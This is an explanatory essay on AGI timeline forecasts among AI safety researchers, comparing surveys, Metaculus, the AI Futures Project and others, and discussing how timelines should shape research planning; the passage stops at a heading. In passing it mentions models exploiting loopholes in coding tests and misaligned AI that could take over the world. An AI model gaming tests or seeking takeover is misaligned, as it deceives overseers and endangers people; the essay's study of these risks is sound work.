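# AGI timelines among AI safety researchers: is ten to fifteen years realistic, and how should research be planned?

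## What is being forecast, and why the date matters to safety research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work humans do or, on a narrower definition, nearly all of their cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent such systems from causing catastrophic harm, which the systems might do if they pursued goals their developers never intended. Some of this research takes months and some takes a decade or more, so anyone who chooses or funds a project is making an assumption about when AGI will arrive.

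A researcher who assumes in December 2026 that AGI is ten to fifteen years away expects it between 2036 and 2041. To judge whether that is realistic, she first needs to know which event forecasters are predicting and what they mean when they name a year.

### A timeline is a distribution

In this field, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. Here is one for an invented forecaster.

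| By the end of | Her probability that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 35% |
| 2032 | 43% |
| 2033 | 50% |
| 2035 | 60% |
| 2041 | 75% |
| 2060 | 90% |

The last 10% covers every year after 2060 and the possibility that AGI never comes. Her 25% date is 2030, and her median date, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2033. If a journalist shortened this to "AGI in 2033", most readers would wrongly take it as a prediction that AGI will arrive that year. She gives 2033 itself a 7% chance (50 minus 43), and even her most likely single year, the mode, is 2031 with only 10%. She also gives a one in four chance of AGI coming after 2041. This is the tail of her forecast, a long run of years that are each unlikely but together too likely for a planner to ignore.

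Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too, because AGI can't arrive earlier than today, while delays have no upper limit. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project (a group that models AI progress), gave one such forecast in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding work. He gave a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart. He has since moved his dates earlier, but the example shows how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single date such as 2032.

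In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspaper articles that treated the title as a confident prediction. Several of them compared the group's old modal year with a newer median-based figure and reported the difference as a delay, though part of it came only from the change of statistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, had moved his median for AGI from 2028 when the scenario came out to late 2030.

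### Four things people date

The broadest of the common milestones is the ability to automate most jobs. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than humans, whether or not employers adopted it. Those roles include builders, barbers and waiters, so the definition also requires capable robots. Several respondents said this made their forecasts later, and one would have subtracted one to three years if the question had covered only computer jobs.

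A second group of definitions leaves out physical work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters using the definition "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", but acknowledged that this only loosely matched what some of them were predicting. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The AGI question on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, mixes the two approaches, as one of its four conditions requires general robotic ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours,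 finds this definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest, and too lax because an AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The third milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), is much narrower. It is, roughly, the point at which an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. It doesn't require AI that can practise law or wire a house. It matters because from then on AI development is no longer limited by human researchers, and the broader milestones may follow quickly. The AI Futures Project places two other milestones around it. The automated coder comes earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. "Top-expert-dominating AI"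 (TED-AI) usually comes later. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to AGI in the cognitive sense.

Lastly, some people forecast when AI will have a given effect on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had goals its developers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and the world will probably be badly disrupted afterwards. It could come before the jobs milestone, since AI could transform society by speeding up science while people still do some jobs, such as cutting hair.

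| Milestone | Physical work included? | A recent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | Yes | Median 2033 (59 AI safety leaders, February 2026) |
| AI able to do nearly all cognitive work | No | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No, and AI research only | Likely during 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
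| AI that transforms society | Only through its effects | Median 2038 (Ord, for Forethought) |

Different people answered each time, so the differences between these rows can't be attributed to the definitions alone. The second row's target sounds easier because it doesn't require robots, yet its median is seventeen years later than the first. The stricter wording ("every" occupation, and the 90th percentile) explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The 2050 figure also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is about a 40% chance by 2050, which would put the 50% date later, though this is only a rough way to combine medians.

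The same people, using the same evidence, can give different forecasts depending on how they define the milestone. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was about two and a half years earlier than his median for TED-AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, while their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

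The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain why they weren't. Perhaps respondents considered adoption anyway, or pictured manual work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The second group had also just considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full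 automation seem harder. The format of the question also had a large effect. For the "every task" milestone, people who gave a year for a set probability reached 50% after 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a set year reached it after 34. The forecasts are now three years old and of little use, but the gaps between them are a reason to check the exact question behind any forecast.

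Forecasters might still disagree even if they settled their terms. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did the primary drafting, which the researchers directed and checked. The review separates three targets that people often confuse: what AI can do, how widely organisations deploy it, and how far it transforms society. The researchers think this confusion explains some of the disagreement, but they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

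### Foundational and empirical safety research

How much the date matters depends on the kind of research. Foundational safety research studies the theory and basic science of safe AI, and its practical use is years away. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals, is the usual example. *How theory can help AI safety* gives one of its open questions. Suppose an AI behaves approximately like a utility maximiser, meaning that it picks whatever action scores highest on some fixed measure of value, and that measure matches human values imperfectly. How good or bad should we expect the future to be in the long run? The paper says that many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer, and that nobody has a theorem that provides it. There is no obvious experiment to run either. In *Agent foundations*, a practitioner finds it hard even to think how experiments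 would be relevant, and describes days of reading maths books and pacing around thinking.

Empirical safety research studies the behaviour and training of existing models, and its results can be used within months or a few years. A typical project might give a model coding tasks whose automatic tests contain a loophole, count how often the model exploits the loophole instead of solving the task, change the training, and count again. The team would know within weeks whether the change helped, and an AI company could adopt it in its next model.

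The two kinds of work differ in how long they take to become useful, which does not quite match how easy they are to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists formal methods, along with experiments, among the things that make safety research easier to evaluate. But a proof that is quick to verify may still be ten years away from helping anyone build a safe system.

### Three questions in a row

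For the empirical project above, it makes little difference whether AGI comes in 2034 or 2044. For agent foundations it may decide whether the work was worth starting. Whether it was depends on three questions, each of which builds on the one before:

1. When does AGI arrive?
2. How soon does superintelligence follow?
3. Does slow research finish first?

The arrival of AGI may not be the real deadline for safety research. In the November 2026 post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, a widely read commentator on AI, lists the different events people mean by "timelines". One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come at almost the same time as AGI if the passage from AGI to superintelligence (the "takeoff") lasts a few months. If the takeoff lasts several years, researchers can use those years too, with very capable AI to help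 them.

Suppose a theorist begins a nine-year project in January 2027 and finishes at the end of 2035. The invented forecaster puts a 60% chance on AGI by then, so if AGI is the deadline, the theorist has a 40% chance of finishing in time. If the deadline is three years after AGI, she finishes in time as long as AGI has not arrived by the end of 2032, and her chance rises to 57%. Both figures slightly overstate the project's chances of being useful in time, because somebody still has to turn the finished theory into a method that AI companies use. They may also leave out some of the project's value, since *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an incomplete research agenda is still worth something because later AI systems could take it up.

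The theorist would have judged her projects wrongly if she had known only the median. Told "2033", she would have dropped the nine-year project as hopeless, when it had a 40% chance of finishing before AGI. She might also have felt safe with a six-year project ending in December 2032, although the forecaster thinks it 43% likely that AGI arrives first. Forecasters who agree on the median can also disagree about what to fund. A second forecaster could share the 2033 median but be 95% sure of AGI by the end of 2035, which would give the nine-year project at most a 5% chance.

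For this reason Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to prepare for a range of scenarios rather than optimise for a point estimate. Zvi thinks a plan is not good if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Planning also depends on how much the work would change the outcome, which may differ between scenarios even when the work is the same. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this leverage.

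"Is ten to fifteen years realistic?" can therefore mean several things. The invented forecaster's median falls outside the window of 2036 to 2041, and she gives the window only a 15% chance. Yet she gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives in 2036 or later, or never. Someone who wants to know the most likely date will care about the median and the 15%. The theorist needs the 40% figure, because her project fails only if AGI comes too early.

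## Reading the expert forecasts side by side

The most direct evidence of what people in AI safety expect is the February 2026 survey with the median of 2033. It polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of something similarly permanent). Before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing and, optionally, the year for a 25% chance. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. Their 50% years ranged from 2027 to 2045, with the middle half running from 2031 to 2036. Of these respondents, 22% gave 2030 or earlier and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. Among the 48 who also gave a 25% year, the median was 2030.

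Several other forecasts can be compared with this one. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them. Metaculus keeps a running forecast that anyone can join. Toby Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander have also given dates clear enough to compare, Ord in an interview with Wiblin (2026) on 2 July 2026 and Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

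| Who | Number asked | Date asked | Definition | 25% date | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 59 | February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | 2030 | 2033 | Middle half of people's medians: 2031 to 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | At least 264, counting the superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2039* | 2050* | 75% date: 2065* |
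| The institute's superforecasters | Counted above | April–May 2026 | Same | – | 2047* | – |
| Authors of AI papers, asked about tasks | 1,580, counting the next row | December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | – | 2042 | – |
| Authors of AI papers, asked about occupations | Counted above | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | – | 2098 | – |
| Metaculus forecasters | About 1,800 | Second half of 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including robotic ability | – | November 2030 | – |
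| The same Metaculus question, a year earlier | About 1,800 | October 2025 | Same | October 2028 | June 2033 | 75% date: June 2045 |
| Toby Ord | 1 | July 2026 | AI could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | – | 2038 | – |
| Scott Alexander | 1 | 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 75% date: 2045 |

Dates with a star assume that AGI comes before 2100. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

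### What the spreads measure

The last column mixes two quantities. For the Summit, it measures disagreement between people. Each attendee gave one median date, and half of those medians fell within a five-year band. For Alexander, it measures one person's uncertainty, and his 25% and 75% dates are eighteen years apart. The Summit's "2031 to 2036" therefore shows how closely the attendees' medians agree, not the period in which AGI will probably arrive. Every attendee could be as unsure about the later years as Alexander, whose 75% date is eleven years after his median, without changing the survey's results.

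The organisers didn't ask for a 75% date, so the results don't show how much probability the attendees put on AGI arriving in the 2040s or later. The value of a slow research project depends mostly on that probability.

### Removing the condition from the 2050 date

The institute's 2050 can't go straight into a comparison with the Summit's 2033, because it assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% turns the conditional dates into plain ones:

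| By | Chance of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' plain median lies between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between the forecasts for those two years crosses 50% in about 2057. The same method gives roughly a 24% chance of AGI by the end of 2041. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which puts them at about 40% by 2047.

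These figures are approximate because the median answer on whether AGI comes before 2100 and the median answer on when it comes may belong to different people. In a panel of three, for example, one member might be 95% sure of AGI before 2100 with a conditional median of 2040, another 80% sure with a conditional median of 2060, and the third 30% sure with a conditional median of 2050. The panel's medians would be 80% and 2050, a combination no member gave. The multiplication works when the people surest that AGI is coming also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. That pattern seems plausible for a real panel, so 40% by 2050 is probably not far off.

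The institute's wording also makes the date later than most other definitions would. The system has to be commercially available, so a model an AI company kept for its own research wouldn't count, however capable it was. And most of a large panel has to agree that the system qualifies, which could take a while.

Another of the panel's answers suggests this matters. The institute asked where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching the top two levels, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. The arithmetic above gives only about a 22% chance of AGI by the same year. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but some panelists seem to expect AI to change society as much as farming did without yet being AGI in the institute's sense.

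### Who was asked

When the Summit results appeared online, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the sample. He thought the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared the views of one social cluster, whose workplaces include Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, have them read memos by the cluster's most prominent members, poll them, and then present the result as what the field's leaders think.

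In their reply, the organisers accepted that the group leaned this way and considered this fair for an event about existential risk. They thought Kulveit overstated the effect of the memos, because attendees' votes had soon decided which memos became prominent and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. This part of the dispute was mainly about the survey's questions on spending priorities. A memo arguing for more work on one kind of risk gives readers little reason to change when they expect AGI.

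The choice of invitees is a more serious problem for the forecast dates. Another critic listed five groups outside the cluster that also think hard about AI risk, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. A further commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to work on AI safety, so a survey of the field's leaders will mostly miss them. Researchers who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a summit on existential security.

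The survey data give this last argument some support. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, so inviting people because they are worried should also make the group's forecasts earlier. The correlation was weak (−0.25), but nearly all attendees were already worried, and a correlation usually looks weaker in a group that varies so little. The relationship may well be stronger among AI researchers in general.

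AI Impacts recruits in almost the opposite way, by writing to every author it can reach from six leading AI conferences and journals. For the latest round, according to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published there in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The group tries to keep opinions from affecting who responds, the survey's leader writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For example, the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the group paid respondents. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so very few quit after seeing what the survey was about.

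The remaining biases probably make the surveyed researchers' date for AGI too late. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level machines sooner. Staff at the leading AI companies, who see new models first, are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If these staff expect AGI earlier than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, including too few of them makes the survey's date later.

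The AI Impacts respondents' median for "every task" is 2042, nine years later than the Summit's. Part of the difference must come from the harder milestone, and part from AI Impacts running its survey fourteen months earlier. Selection in both samples probably explains much of the rest. The Summit lacks people who think AGI is remote, while the AI Impacts survey includes many people who have never studied the question. In 2023, only about 10% of its respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. As 80,000 Hours points out, publishing a good paper on a type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at predicting the whole field. The respondents' earlier forecasts for specific tasks also mostly proved too late.

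Every other group has the same problem. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. In January 2025, the heads of AI companies were talking about AGI within two to five years. They know more than anyone about the next generation of systems, but they also have investors to impress. The best-informed people tend to have the strongest reasons to believe in, or advertise, an early date.

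### How the question was put

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, which makes its survey an unusually clean test of wording. Researchers asked about "every task" should therefore hold the same views, on average, as those asked about "every occupation". In the December 2024 round, the first group's forecast was 2042 and the second's was 2098, a 56-year gap that selection can't explain.

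This gap has appeared in every recent round, though it shrank from about a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023. Respondents may be thinking about adoption despite their instructions. Sarma and colleagues, who specialize in AGI forecasting, made the same mistake when they described the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may also have thought of a few occupations, such as the priesthood, that people would reserve for humans however good the machines became.

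For safety planning, the "tasks" version is the better guide. An AI that can do every task can do AI research, and the danger doesn't depend on every occupation being automated. Zvi complains in *AI Impacts Survey* that this milestone is still very demanding, since it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. The date depends entirely on the hardest task. The Summit's definition requires only 90% of job roles, so it could be met even if the hardest tenth took another twenty years.

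A lower bar for AGI produces earlier forecasts. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, covers a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers conducted in the first nine days of October 2026. It gives the definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers polled, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so about two-thirds expected it by the autumn of 2031. This was a small online poll and deserves little weight as a forecast. But AI clearly doesn't yet meet the institute's standard of beating top professionals in every office occupation, so these respondents and the institute's panel must have had different things in mind.

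The Metaculus definition is hard to place on this scale. Besides the robotics condition, *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges, who can send it text, images and audio and ask deliberately difficult questions. A system could pass this test and still be far from able to run a company's accounts for a year. The Metaculus date could therefore be earlier or later than a date for automating most jobs, depending on whether long projects or robotics prove harder.

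Ord's milestone, which he dates to 2038, could come well before AI takes over most jobs. He told Wiblin that even a newly built superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, ready for any entry-level post but without the experience to run a large company. Gaining that experience could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. If he is right, his date for the Summit's definition would be later than 2038. He also thinks that self-improving AI probably won't cause an explosion in capabilities, one of his main disagreements with forecasters who expect AGI in the next year or two. But he says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

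### When they answered

The Metaculus forecasts show how far opinion can move while the question stays the same. A user, Anthony (2020), opened the AGI question in January 2020, and that year the median was as much as fifty years away. By October 2025 it was June 2033. It was still 2033 in February 2026, which 80,000 Hours noted was two years later than it had been a year before. It then moved earlier, to November 2030. A companion question about "weakly general" AI, which sets a lower bar, had a median of June 2028 in June 2026 and has since moved to September 2027.

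Swings of two years in each direction within about two years show roughly how imprecise these numbers are. The one-year difference between Alexander's 2034 and the Summit's 2033 means nothing, and the three years between the Summit and the latest Metaculus figure may not mean much either. The gap between the Summit and the institute's experts is far too large to dismiss this way. Outdated answers don't explain it either, because the institute asked its panel about two months after the Summit survey.

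The answers in the AI Impacts survey were more than eighteen months old when published and are now two years old. The median forecast moved from 2047 to 2042 between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, and another shift of five years earlier would put it inside the 2036 to 2041 window. AI Impacts warns that its respondents' forecasts are rough estimates and not highly reliable.

### Before, within or after 2036 to 2041

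Of these forecasts, only Ord's has a median inside the ten-to-fifteen-year window. The medians of the Summit attendees, the Metaculus forecasters, Alexander and the AI Futures Project all fall before it. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project called a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. The AI authors' median is 2042 when they are asked about tasks, one year after the window, but more than half a century after it when they are asked about occupations. The medians of the institute's experts and superforecasters also fall well after the window.

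A forecast that combines the early and late groups' views can have its median in the ten-to-fifteen-year window even if AGI is not likely to arrive then. Suppose a researcher thinks the Summit attendees and the institute's experts are equally likely to have the right picture. Her median could well fall in the late 2030s, but much of her probability would be in the early 2030s and much of the rest after 2050. She would need plans for both periods, and a plan built around 2038 might suit neither.

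Among AI safety leaders, a median of ten to fifteen years is a minority position, but not a fringe one. Of the 59 Summit respondents, 27% (about sixteen people) had a median in 2036 or later. The chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2041 is more useful for deciding whether to start slow work. Linear interpolation between the published dates puts that chance at about 34% for Alexander and about 76% for the institute's experts.

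## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

One way to choose between forecasts as far apart as Scott Alexander's and the Forecasting Research Institute's is to check whose earlier forecasts came true. No forecast of AGI itself has come true yet, so the evidence consists of predicted AGI dates that have passed and recent forecasts of things people can already measure, such as test scores and revenue.

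### Seventy years of AGI dates

People have made confident predictions about AI since the field began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test about 30% of the time. In the test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, beginning with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

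In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away against a database of 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 they counted as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions in the database that had already failed clustered in much the same way.

Their better-known claim, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, rests on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they thought a column showed who was an expert, when it actually recorded how each predictor had reached a date. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and an amateur. When Armstrong sorted the data again, the clustering mostly remained. AGI researchers chose a date 10 to 25 years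 ahead 54% of the time and futurists 47%, but other AI researchers did so only 27% of the time.

A forecast of "ten to fifteen years" today is at the near end of that range. It may be right, but people gave similar forecasts in earlier decades and were wrong, so anyone who gives it now should be able to name the evidence that would have made them say "thirty" instead.

Armstrong and Sotala blame the poor record partly on missing feedback. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but experts forecasting AGI can do neither. Forecasts of next year's test scores come closer to meeting these conditions.

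### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote a widely read argument for taking AGI by 2030 seriously, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

Two of his measures are the benchmarks FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competition programming. A third is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

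| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
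| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Most experts and superforecasters on the panel made lower benchmark forecasts than Todd, so they missed by more than he did. The time-horizon forecasts went out of date fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

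In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and predicts two more will soon forecast too low.

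Todd chose which forecasts to score and included his own. The five misses are also much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, because better models raise both test scores and revenue. Still, an earlier and larger exercise found the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament, in which respondents underestimated AI progress and superforecasters underestimated it most.

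Other checks came out better for the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the actual result of about 40%. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked the dates that 352 experts gave for 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and on a first overall count the experts had been about right. Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, but their misses for 2026 were large and nearly all underestimates.

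### The mathematics forecast

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem in about 2054. The question referred to problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

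In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. As of Todd's October article, the claim had not been formally validated. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

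unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. It is also unclear how much of the proof to credit to AI. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and he wrote in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Even allowing for these doubts, the forecast of 2054 now looks decades too late.

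This matters more than another high test score. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight, but the gap turned out narrower. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict. But mathematics has the advantage that software can check proofs, while most work, such as devising a business strategy or negotiating a legal settlement, has no comparable check.

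### How AI 2027 held up

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed checkable forecast. People took it seriously partly because of a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo forecasting the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could mistake the essay for a slightly garbled history of what had since happened.

In the project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. They calculated the pace of progress on each prediction and estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

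That average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. When the AI Futures Project averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean rose to 75%, but the group trusted that figure less because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

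By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had newer data but also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from dropping those predictions.

The scenario allowed about 21 months from publication to full coding automation. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. In February the forecasters postponed the 65% date to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

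Their own medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026:

| Forecast made | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
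| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

"AGI" here means TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's top-expert milestone. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The AGI dates for April 2026 are the previous medians minus 1.5 years, the amount by which the project said both medians had moved.

Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2035 after corrections to the project's first forecasting model and early results from its replacement. In April 2026, he and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year after trying a new Anthropic model. He based that revision on his impression of the model rather than on a measurement.

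Confusing AGI with the automated coder makes the forecasting record look worse or better than it is. Observer (2026) reported that the forecasters had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match their medians for the automated coder. Their AGI medians at the time were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035.

Kokotajlo's longer record also differs from the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found. If he had always predicted AGI a fixed number of years away, his date would have slipped by a year every year. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was 2029 in August 2021 and about mid-2029 in April 2026, although it ranged from 2027 to the end of 2030 in between. This doesn't show that 2029 is correct, but it means that for five years he has kept to a forecast that could soon be proved wrong.

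### What the misses say about AGI dates

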